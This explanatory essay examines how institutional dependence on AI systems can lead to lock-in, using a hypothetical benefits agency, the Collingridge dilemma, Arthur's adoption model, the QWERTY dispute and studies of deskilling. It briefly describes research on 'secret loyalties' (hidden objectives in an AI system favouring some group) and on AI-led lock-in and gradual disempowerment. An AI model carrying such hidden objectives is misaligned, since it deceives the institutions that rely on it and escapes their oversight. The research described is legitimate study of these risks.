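# Dependence on AI systems as a route to lock-in

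## Dependence, lock-in and harms learned too late

Institutions that adopt an AI system may come to depend on it before anyone knows what harm it does. This can lead to what researchers call lock-in, where an arrangement persists because it is too difficult or expensive to change, even when most of those affected would prefer another. Scholars of technology raised this concern decades ago about cars, nuclear power and other large systems, and economists have studied why markets stick with particular products. With AI, the concern ranges from a government office that cannot change its software supplier to the possibility of one set of values, or one group of rulers, holding for centuries.

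In a hypothetical case, a national benefits agency pays housing support to 400,000 households and employs 900 people to assess claims by hand. It buys an AI system, built on a general-purpose language model, that reads application forms, bank statements and doctors' letters and recommends a decision. The system is quick and mostly right. After two years the agency closes the manual office, lets the assessors go and ends the course that trained them. Parliament, pleased with the speed, cuts the legal deadline for a decision from eight weeks to one. In the fifth year an auditor finds that officials in another ministry have had access to the system since the second year. They have been using it to identify claimants whose bank statements show donations to opposition parties, and opening fraud investigations against them.

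The head of the agency wants to switch the system off and has the legal power to do it. But the agency now depends on the system, meaning that it can no longer do its work acceptably without it. A few rehired assessors could still decide some claims by hand in six or seven weeks. That would have met the legal deadline before Parliament shortened it, but it is now far too slow.

The switching cost is everything an institution must spend or forgo to replace or remove a system. For the agency, it includes wages for new staff, a new training course and the rent that families cannot pay while the office rehires. The unpaid rent may be the largest part, though it appears in no budget.

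A controller is a company, government or person able to change, restrict or withdraw a system. The supplier is one because it can update or retire the model, and the government is one because it decides who gets access. It is doubtful that the agency still counts as one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could bring down a civilisation, describes how an organisation in much the same position as the agency can keep its legal authority and physical access but still find it hard to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. According to the paper, an institution can avoid this by maintaining a fallback, meaning a way of doing the work without the system.

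If the agency keeps the system because leaving would be too great a burden, the arrangement is locked in. Keeping it can still be rational, because once the office has gone, a sudden shutdown might hurt claimants more than the spying does. A decent official could choose to carry on while regretting the decisions that left no better choice. But the agency can also misjudge this comparison, because it bears much of the burden of leaving while the claimants bear the harm of staying.

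### Three scales of lock-in

At the smallest scale, lock-in is vendor dependence, where an institution is tied to one supplier's product. Its files are in that supplier's format and its staff know that supplier's interface, but a rival's system would do the job if somebody paid for the move. At the scale of the whole institution, lock-in means it cannot work without AI from some supplier, because its staffing and legal deadlines assume the speed of AI.

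A driver can change from one make of car to another in an afternoon, but giving up driving is much harder. *Locked into the car* (2018), from Australia's learned academies (ACOLA), attributes this to mass adoption and to the roads, car parks and repair shops that came with it. The benefits agency could likewise change supplier, but it would gain very little, because the new model would read the same bank statements and the officials in the other ministry could ask it the same question.

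At the largest scale, lock-in affects a whole civilisation. Formation Research, a small nonprofit founded to study lock-in, defines lock-in risk as the probability that features of the world, typically negative elements of human culture, become stable for a long time. To make this measurable, it counts a feature as locked in if it stays constant between two dates far apart, within error bounds that the researcher sets for each study. In the essay *Here Are The Pathways*, the organisation's founder, Lamerton, takes "a long time" to mean centuries, millennia or more, and concedes that the definition is somewhat vague and that even a precise one would be extremely hard to put into practice.

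Formation Research defines lock-in by duration, not by cost or preference. Its definition covers the Great Wall of China but not a benefits agency stuck with a bad system for fifteen years. The organisation accepts that the Wall qualifies, and reserves its concern for lock-ins that are harmful, oppressive, persistent or widespread. A less confusing name for the long-lived kind is permanent lock-in, meaning lock-in of values, power or institutions that lasts for centuries or indefinitely.

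Evidence about software contracts does not by itself show that dependence on AI could cause lock-in lasting centuries. Lamerton tried to supply the missing steps in an earlier post, *Organisation-Level Lock-In Risk Interventions* (2025). In this scenario, an AI company wins the race in its field, its model becomes everyone's default, the company uses that position to set the field's rules, and the same leadership stays in control indefinitely. If the field were the whole world, that control would be worldwide. Lamerton offers this as conjecture after about five hours' thought, and it depends mostly on that last assumption, since controlling a market is far from controlling a society.

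*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) applies the term to beliefs, defining lock-in as a belief's irreversible entrenchment. It models a group of N agents, human and AI, who revise their estimates of some quantity based on one another's estimates. The

parameters λ₁ and λ₂ represent how much the humans and the AI trust each other, and the outcome depends on whether (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1. Simulated groups converged on the truth when this product was 0.9, but all 15 runs at 1.1 converged on a false value. These are simulations, and real people have other sources of information. Still, the model describes a kind of lock-in that doesn't depend on switching costs, since the group keeps its false belief because its members keep confirming it to one another.

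### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge set out the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when people cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

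Collingridge's dilemma has two parts. The information problem is that many effects do not exist until people have built a technology into products, spread it and changed their habits around it, so studying the early version harder would not reveal them. The power problem is that by then some people have an interest in keeping the technology, and other technologies depend on it. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track.

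Liebert and Schmidt also find that the dilemma rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and power. One way to combine them is to compare two dates. Let K be the date at which people know enough about a harm to justify acting, and let C be the date after which change requires more sacrifice than they will accept. There is time for correction only if K comes before C, and the window is then C − K years long. Liebert and Schmidt complain that Collingridge is vague about what "early" and "late" mean. This matters because K depends on who is looking for harm, and C depends on how much those in charge will sacrifice to end it.

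Historical cases contradict the starkest form of the dilemma, in which C always comes first. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, describes several. Many new machines do harm by familiar means, such as smoke or waste, whose effects regulators already understand, so K comes early. In civil aviation and nuclear power, knowledge of rare accidents stayed poor, but a fairly small number of competent operators built redundant protections into the system from the start. The nuclear example is notable because Collingridge thought nuclear power showed the dilemma most strongly. With car exhaust, regulators acted late and then largely caught up. The article cautions that catching up counts as success only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

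AI only partly shares these advantages. The same article places it among weakly defined technologies, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology, where one name covers many different capabilities and rules written for the name tend to regulate the wrong things. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, adds a reason why K may come later for general-purpose AI than for older software. To build a narrow tool, somebody had to describe the task and measure performance on it, and questions about safety came up along the way. A general-purpose model will attempt the task without any of that work, and a new application requires only a prompt. In the benefits agency, the question about party donations needed no new software or purchase order, so nothing required an official to ask whether it was allowed.

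The power problem is less clear-cut. Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology, as Genus and Stirling list them, are long lead times, large units, heavy capital and reliance on specialised infrastructure. Most of these apply to the supplier, with its data centres, but almost none apply to the agency's subscription to a language model. When the agency bought the subscription, it could have stopped using the model within a week. It lost that flexibility because an office emptied, a training course lapsed and the law changed. Some critics of Collingridge think the dilemma separates technology too sharply from society, and their criticism has some force here, since these changes happened outside the technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) likewise treats the dilemma as a product of human decisions and institutions. Collingridge did not think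 the dilemma insurmountable either, and proposed ways round it, such as keeping several technical options open.

### Side effects and chosen uses

Suppose the auditor had instead found that the system underrates claims from people writing in their second language. Nobody wanted this fault, and though the supplier may be slow to admit it, the supplier gains little from it. The remedy is mostly technical. Somebody measures the error and either corrects the model or sends the affected claims to a human, and the agency pays claimants what it owes them.

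The search for opposition donors is different because officials chose it, and the system did what they hoped it would do. A more accurate model would serve them better. A rule about access, a log that outsiders can read, a court, or the prospect of prison might stop them. This is repurposing, which means using a system for a purpose other than the one an institution adopted it for. A ban on every new use would be a poor remedy, because repurposing can be harmless or even admirable. For example, the same records might help to find families who qualify for support and have never claimed it.

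The two kinds of harm also come to light differently. Nobody knows about a side effect until somebody gathers the evidence. With a chosen use, at least one person knows from the first day, and the date K depends on secrecy, leaks and auditors. Better testing before adoption would have helped the second-language claimants but not the donors, because in their case there was nothing to find at that time.

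*Social Control of Technological Risks* makes a related distinction between risks that come from a technology's own properties and risks that depend on how people respond to it. The two distinctions only partly overlap. Smartphones made driving more dangerous because of how drivers behaved, yet nobody set out to cause crashes. According to the article, where risk depends on behaviour, rules aimed at the technology tend to be misplaced, and rules aimed at its users are harder to enforce and more likely to affect their liberties. This is most often true of general capabilities that people can use for many purposes, and language models are among the most general products.

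Some harms start as accidents and become policy. This would happen if the finance ministry noticed that the second-language error saves money and delayed the repair for that reason.

For either kind, removing the whole system is seldom the first remedy to try. Collingridge used the term control cost for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, and it can be far below the switching cost. Cutting off the other ministry's access, for example, might take an afternoon. The agency needs a credible threat to leave only if the smaller remedy fails, which is most likely when the controller is the party that chose the harmful use. Dependence matters most in that case, because a government that wants its list of donors can refuse the smaller remedy, knowing that the agency cannot bear the switching cost.

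### From adoption to permanence

The argument that dependence on AI leads to lock-in joins these pieces into a chain:

1. Institutions adopt an AI system before they know its harms or what else people could use it for.
2. They become dependent on it.
3. The harm, or the harmful use, comes to light only afterwards.
4. Leaving by then costs more than the institutions will pay.
5. The purposes of whoever controls the system become hard to dislodge.
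6. The arrangement lasts for centuries or indefinitely.

Any step can fail even if the earlier ones have happened, so a long sequence is less likely to be completed than it seems when reading through it. If adoption has happened and each of the other five steps has an illustrative 70% chance given the one before, the chance of reaching the last is about 17%. But even if the sequence stops after the fourth step, claimants still live with a harmful system for years, so there is reason to be careful about adoption even if the harm would not be permanent.

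Several recent works apply parts of the chain to AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the Collingridge dilemma with the pacing problem, the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, and reports that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats these AI systems as infrastructure whose spread across sectors makes it harder to evaluate them and decide who is responsible for them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, quotes an anonymous participant who wrote that overreliance "evolves silently" and is extremely difficult to reverse once institutions have absorbed it. This comment clearly describes steps two to four, but it is one person's view and not a finding of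 the survey.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) address dependence most directly in *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper for ICML, a major machine learning conference. They define "AI lock-in" as excessive reliance that leads to deskilling (the loss of a human ability because a machine now does the task) and leaves people exposed when AI systems become unavailable or compromised. They use detailed scenarios to argue that it is already emerging among individuals, across societies and at the level of nations. They worry most about a service stopping because of a breakdown or a geopolitical conflict. The benefits agency has the opposite problem, because too much depends on its service to stop it, but both problems arise from the lack of a fallback.

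Formation Research starts from lock-in itself and sorts cases by whether humans bring them about alone, humans bring them about with AI, or AI systems lead them. Most of the routes in *Here Are The Pathways* involve somebody seizing or hoarding power. The route closest to the benefits agency's situation is gradual disempowerment, a term from Kulveit and colleagues (2025) for a slow and irreversible loss of human influence, with reliance on autonomous AI as its main mechanism. Formation Research has since narrowed its work to secret loyalties, which are hidden objectives in an AI system that favour some person or group. Lamerton gives the reasons in *why formation research is working on secret loyalties*. A secret loyalty in the agency's system would be a use chosen by someone other than the agency's staff, who could not easily see it.

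## Why leaving a technology gets more expensive over time

The benefits agency lost its freedom to leave partly through particular decisions, such as closing the manual office, and partly through a more general process. Many technologies improve as more people use them, because makers learn from faults, training courses appear and other companies make compatible products. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. As a result, a user who leaves gives up more each year.

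### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of this process in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and an article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also benefits its adopters more when more people have already adopted it.

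For someone who prefers B, technology A is worth a + s·n_A and technology B is worth b + s·n_B. Here n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already chosen each, s is the gain per earlier adopter, and b − a is the strength of the preference for B. This person will choose A anyway once

n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s.

Suppose that, before counting other users, a person values B at 50 (b) and A at 30 (a), and that each user of a technology adds 0.5 (s) to its value. A then needs a lead of 40 users to make up the difference of 20. When A has 100 users and B has 60, both are worth 80. Once A gains one more user, everybody who chooses after that picks A, including those who would have liked B better, so A's lead keeps growing.

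Those who prefer A have a threshold of their own, and if their preference is equally strong, the market locks in to whichever technology first gets 41 adoptions ahead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix on the mathematics, treats the lead until then as a random walk, in which each adoption is equally likely to favor either technology. By the standard formulas for such walks, A has a 50% chance of winning at the start and about a 74% chance once it is 20 ahead. Lock-in takes about 1,700 adoptions on average, so the outcome can stay open for a long time. If A's supporters had a weaker preference, of only 5, A's chance at the start would be about 21%.

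Users in the model never leave a technology, but the same arithmetic applies to a user who wants to. Once A leads by 200, its extra users are worth 100 to each person on it. Someone with a preference of 20 for B would lose 80 by moving, and this loss rises by half a point with each new adopter of A. Before lock-in, a government that wanted to help B could have raised the threshold from 40 to 50 with a subsidy of 5 per adopter. Now it would have to pay more than 80 per adopter. Arthur concluded that small subsidies fail after lock-in, while large ones risk driving out the dominant technology and causing lock-in to its rival.

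Lock-in requires returns that keep rising as more people adopt a technology. If returns level off, two competing technologies can both survive, and if they diminish, the two share the market. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns because the good dam sites run out. An AI supplier that learns from its customers' corrections might have increasing returns, at least until further corrections teach it little.

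Arthur also showed that a market can lock in to the worse technology. In a second example, everyone has the same tastes. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A or 4 from B. A's payoff rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's would rise by 3. Each newcomer picks A because it is worth more at the time. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it instead.

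### The dispute over the keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes a real case. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arranged the keys of an early typewriter by trial and error to stop its metal typebars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had about 5,000 of these machines. Rival designs without typebars didn't need the layout, but their main makers began to offer it too between 1895 and 1905.

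David attributes the lock-in of Remington's QWERTY keyboard to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used that layout from the beginning. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that offices had. David names three conditions for this kind of lock-in. The parts of the system must depend on each other, as keyboards and typists do. The system must get cheaper for each user as it spreads. And people must have made investments they cannot easily undo, such as a typist's habits. Retraining typists was becoming more expensive while converting machines was becoming cheaper, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists' habits.

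David also thought that the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. The evidence was a US Navy experiment from the 1940s, in which typists were retrained on a rival layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. The retraining seemed to pay for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They described the Navy study's faults in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in Reason magazine. The experimenters compared the first and last tests of 14 typists who moved to Dvorak's layout. For 18 typists who stayed with QWERTY, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Starting from that average instead of the first test cut the recorded QWERTY improvement by almost half. Dvorak, then a naval officer, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

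A later test for the US General Services Administration reached the opposite result. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the new layout as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY. This test was better designed than the earlier one, though it included only 20 people.

The economic historian Douglas Puffert reviews the dispute over QWERTY in *Path Dependence* and accepts that switching keyboards would not be worth the trouble. He reports an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives, while the studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis found an advantage for Dvorak of 2% to 6% at most. But Puffert also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how typing schools gave QWERTY its lead.

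Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, deny that the QWERTY layout was an accident. They report that in the text of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, letters on neighbouring typebars follow one another only 146 times with QWERTY, against 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. QWERTY therefore suited the first machines very well. They think it has survived because its rivals offer too little improvement to justify switching.

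QWERTY is therefore weak evidence that markets get stuck with bad technologies. *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021) cites laboratory experiments in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of a market staying with an inferior product. David's observation about typists holds up better, because it doesn't depend on Dvorak's layout being superior. It illustrates how the expensive part of a change can move from the equipment to the people who use it.

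### Three degrees of path dependence

Path dependence means that outcomes depend on earlier events as well as present conditions. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis divide it into three degrees. In the first, an early choice lasts but does no harm, like the side on which someone parts their hair. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people fail to take a better option that is known and attainable, even after counting every cost of reaching it.

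Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third degree as a market failure, and expect it to be rare because anyone who sees the better option can profit from it. In Arthur's second example, a company that owned technology B could sell it below cost to the first adopters and recover the money later. Arthur assumed that nobody owned either technology. AI companies own their models, so the objection has some force for the choice between rival suppliers, if someone can foresee which model will turn out better.

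David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that the category of third-degree path dependence is almost empty by definition. If everyone could gain even after paying all the costs of leaving, rational people would already have left. David also objected that the test takes those costs as given, when a different early choice might have avoided them. The reasons a group enters a bad arrangement may also differ from the reasons it cannot leave.

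For harms that appear late, the second degree matters most. If the agency's system underrates claims from people writing in their second language, and nobody could have found this out beforehand, Liebowitz and Margolis would see no inefficiency in the original purchase. They may be right about the purchase, but the claimants are still short of money and the agency still has to decide whether to leave the system. Puffert makes a similar point about the economic cases, most of which involve poor foresight.

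### What an institution has to pay

In Arthur's model, adopters benefit when others adopt the same technology. Institutions and the societies around them also build things around a technology. The historian Thomas P. Hughes called the result technological momentum. He argued that people can shape a technology fairly freely while it is young, but that it shapes them more as it matures and becomes part of other arrangements. He was describing large systems, such as electricity networks, that combine equipment with companies, laws and trained people.

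Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a good example. Spain's gauge differs from France's, which has become more of a nuisance as Spain has joined the European economy. Puffert reports that an estimated conversion cost of 5 billion dollars has ruled out a change. Such costly differences lasted where networks had grown large before the value of a common gauge became apparent. As in the Collingridge dilemma, change had become too expensive by the time people knew they needed it.

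The cost of switching away from an AI system has at least seven parts. The figures here are invented and show the benefits agency's switching costs, in millions, one year and five years after adoption.

| Part of the cost | What it covers at the agency | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Data | Moving case records and staff corrections into a usable form | 2 | 8 |
| Integrations | Rebuilding links to banks, the tax office and the payment system | 4 | 18 |
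| Recertification | Testing and approving the replacement | 4 | 7 |
| Retraining | Hiring and teaching assessors, and the rent families cannot pay meanwhile | 3 | 40 |
| Contracts | Exit fees, and paying for two systems at once | 5 | 5 |
| Law | Restoring the longer deadline, and handling legal claims until then | 0 | 12 |
| Groups that profit | Compensation, lobbying and delay | 2 | 10 |
| Total | | 20 | 100 |

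The contract is the largest cost of leaving in the first year but the smallest in the fifth, so negotiating a cheap exit clause removes very little of the eventual cost. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995) defines pure switching costs as the opportunity cost of obtaining, installing and learning to use a new technology. This covers most of the first four rows, but an institution can also face a change in the law and opposition from people who benefit from the present system. The cost of retraining grows most here because the agency has since closed its manual office, and the loss of skills makes rehiring slow.

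Some of these sums are transfers. If the agency compensates a supplier for lost business, the supplier gains what the agency loses. The payment still gives the agency a reason to stay, even if society as a whole loses nothing by it.

### When leaving pays

Suppose the system does 4 million of harm a year, the harm will continue indefinitely, and leaving would end it at once. With a discount rate of 5%, next year's 4 million counts as about 3.8 million today, the year after's as about 3.6 million, and so on. The whole series adds up to 4 million divided by 0.05, or 80 million. This gives an exit rule, where H is the yearly harm, r the discount rate and S the switching cost:

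leave if H/r > S.

The harm is the same in both years, but leaving costs 20 million in the first year and 100 million in the fifth. If the auditor had found the harm in the first year, leaving would have been worth the cost. By the fifth year it is not, so the agency should stay unless it can find a cheaper remedy than removing the whole system.

H should be the harm the system causes minus the value of anything it does better than its replacement. If the system also saves 1 million a year, H falls to 3 million and the threshold to 60 million. The threshold also depends on the discount rate. With H at 4 million, the agency should be willing to spend 200 million at a rate of 2%, but only 40 million at 10%. These thresholds apply only if the harm would otherwise continue indefinitely. If the agency were going to replace the system in ten years anyway, leaving now would be worth only about 31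 million at a 5% rate.

The larger problem is that the agency does not bear all the harm. If q is the share of the harm that counts in its decision, the rule for leaving becomes qH/r > S. An agency that counts half the harm will spend up to 40 million to leave, and one that counts a tenth will spend up to 8 million. If it counts a quarter, its limit is 20 million, and it would have no reason to leave even after the first year. Whenever the switching cost lies between the agency's limit and 80 million, the agency stays even though leaving would be better overall. An agency could also leave too readily if it ignored the unpaid rent, which families bear.

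Britain's railways may have had this problem with their coal wagons, which stayed small and old-fashioned until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott, who estimated that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the railways had to carry them at set rates or pay their owners high compensation. The savings would also have been small until most of the old wagons had gone. Replacement was therefore unprofitable for the railways, and the old wagons survived until the state nationalised both the railways and the collieries. Another historian, Van Vleck, has defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, though Scott found that few coal users benefited from these.

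### Whether AI makes leaving cheaper

AI might reverse the trend in the table. Old code has often tied institutions to ageing systems that few people still understood, and language models can rewrite it. Many AI suppliers also offer interfaces so similar that a customer can switch models with little new programming. Customers stand to gain most from this when they only want another supplier, as the Pentagon did when it moved to replace Anthropic's model Claude.

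Data and integrations make up 26 million of the agency's fifth-year cost of leaving. If AI cut this to 3 million, the total would fall from 100 million to 77 million. That is below the threshold of 80 million, so the exit rule would favor leaving, and the counterclaim could well be right in some cases. But an agency that counts only half the harm has a threshold of 40 million. It would stay even if AI did all the work on data and integrations for free, because leaving would still cost 74 million.

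People do not necessarily change equipment when it becomes easy to change, as the keyboard shows. According to Reason, altering a typewriter's layout cost about 5 dollars in the 1930s, and computers later brought the cost close to zero. Galbraith and Kay note that almost all modern systems let users rearrange the keys, and that QWERTY remains the most popular design. The trouble of retraining may not fully explain this, since the alternatives may be hardly any better.

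Recent work on AI gives some reason to expect entrenchment to continue. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists path dependence among the ways AI's spread through infrastructure could increase environmental harm, and describes a field dominated by a few models and datasets. If that is right, interchangeable interfaces let users switch only among a few suppliers. The study is based on a literature review and six interviews, and describes the size of these risks as uncertain, so it is better evidence for path dependence as a mechanism than for how much path dependence adds to the cost of leaving.

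Cheaper programming could also lead an agency to build more links that it would have to replace when it leaves a system. Suppose the agency's 18 million for integrations covers 18 links to other systems, at 1 million each. If AI reduces the cost of replacing a link to 100,000, the total falls to 1.8 million. But links would also be cheaper to build, and if the agency built 180 of them, replacing them would again cost 18 million, and many more offices would rely on its system.

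Falling costs can be a reason to put off leaving. If the agency could leave for 77 million today but expects the cost to be 70 million next year, waiting would bring the total to 74 million, including another 4 million of harm. Discounted at 5%, that is about 70 million, so waiting is cheaper. The same reasoning may apply the following year, and the claimants bear the harm each year the agency waits.

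None of this helps much when the controller chose the harmful use. A government that wants a list of opposition donors counts the search as a benefit, so q is negative and the government would keep the system even if leaving were free.

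## How institutions lose the ability to work without AI

The benefits agency's retraining costs rose from 3 million in the first year to 40 million in the fifth, growing more than any other part of its switching cost. The agency lost its skills gradually, over five stages of reliance, and each stage made it harder to return to working without AI.

### Five stages of reliance

At first the AI system is optional. Assessors consult it when they want a second opinion, but they still decide each claim themselves. Any of them can go back to working without it by not opening it.

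Next, using the AI system becomes the default. Every claim comes with a recommendation, and an assessor who disagrees has to explain why. The assessors can still decide claims unaided, but they get less practice. The agency could return to unaided decisions within days by changing a setting and accepting slower work for a while.

Then the agency redesigns the work around the system. Applicants upload whole documents instead of filling in the summaries that assessors used to read, and assessors spend the day approving the system's recommendations. Going back would now take months, because the agency would have to restore the old forms and procedures, but the people who know the job still work there.

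After the agency closes the manual office, it can return to manual assessment only by rehiring the former assessors before they retire or forget the rules. Even prompt rehiring may not be enough to meet Parliament's shorter deadline.

The last stage is a lack of trained successors. The agency ended its training course when it closed the office, but the effect takes years to appear. Eventually nobody can teach the work from experience, and the agency would have to reconstruct it from manuals and old case files while claimants wait. An agency founded after AI became common might start at this stage because it has never employed a manual assessor.

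Some employers may already be moving towards this last stage. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites early studies that found declines in junior hiring at companies adopting AI. Juniors learn much of their skill from simple tasks, which are often the first that AI takes over. A company may not mind, since it can hire experienced people trained elsewhere, but if every company does this, there will eventually be no experienced people left to hire.

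Losing the practical ability to go back could also contribute to gradual disempowerment, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to human operators. The operators spend most of their time watching a machine that works, and have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. These are the hardest cases, and automation has removed the routine work that would have kept the operators in practice. They also lose their feel for the process, since people learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results.

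Bainbridge also warned that automated systems might be "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who were then monitoring the machines, skills "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have" (quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, 2026).

An early evaluation of an AI system can therefore be accurate and still mislead. Suppose the agency's system gets 5% of claims wrong, and former assessors catch four-fifths of the mistakes. Then 1% of claims end in a wrong decision. If their successors catch only one-fifth, 4% do, even though the software hasn't changed.

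Making an AI system more reliable reduces the number of mistakes but also gives people less practice in handling them. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run. In its model, beyond some level of AI capability, a society that has fully delegated a skill and then loses the AI cannot recover the skill through policy alone. This threshold follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed one.

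### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The clinics then switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 examinations done without it in the three months after.

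All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But the patients may have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may also have been more hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI made up for part of the skill it had eroded, but a change in patients or workload could produce the same figures. The average number of advanced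 adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same.

A Norwegian trial did not find that doctors lost skill after using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, though after adjustment for differences between patients, the rate after AI was no real improvement on the rate before it.

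The Polish doctors were tested while they still used AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian design is closer to what happens when an institution removes a system. Its result is encouraging, though the numbers are too small to rule out a modest loss.

Other work on colonoscopy also gives little sign of lasting harm. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found that those who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who trained conventionally. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline, although the doctors may have been improving for other reasons. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls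 the study reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

These doctors all continued to perform colonoscopies by hand, with or without AI. The agency's officers stop deciding claims altogether, so they are more like a group of accountants described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. The accountants had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. The researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that when the employer took the system away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

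### Programming and learning

Several experiments have tested whether people who use AI learn a skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software engineers a task that used unfamiliar code, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial, regards debugging as one of the skills people most need to oversee code written by AI.

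*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Students with AI scored 89% on their tasks, compared with 69% for those without. On a memory test two days later, the students who had worked with AI scored 39%, and the others scored 52%. The students without AI had worked nearly twice as long on one task, so the extra practice may explain some of the difference in memory scores.

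In mathematics, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment with 585 people. After AI help ended, those who had received it solved 71% of fraction problems, compared with 77% for the control group. Fan reviews a larger trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand high-school students. A tutor built on GPT-4 improved their practice scores by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

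Some results are positive. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a single study session without AI raised test scores by about one standard deviation, and a session with AI raised them by roughly a quarter more. Students who had studied with AI kept a smaller advantage a week later. AI access also made students more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores on it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports no harm after participants lost access to AI, and a modest benefit for those with less education.

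The most plausible explanation for the mixed results is that people learn when they still do the thinking themselves. According to Fan, students in the experiment on study sessions who asked AI to explain concepts made most of the gains, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had the AI. But students chose how to use the AI, and better students may have chosen better methods. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) has the same limitation, because the 10,419 competitive programmers it follows also chose how to practise. A practice style that suggested reliance on AI was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for leading contests.

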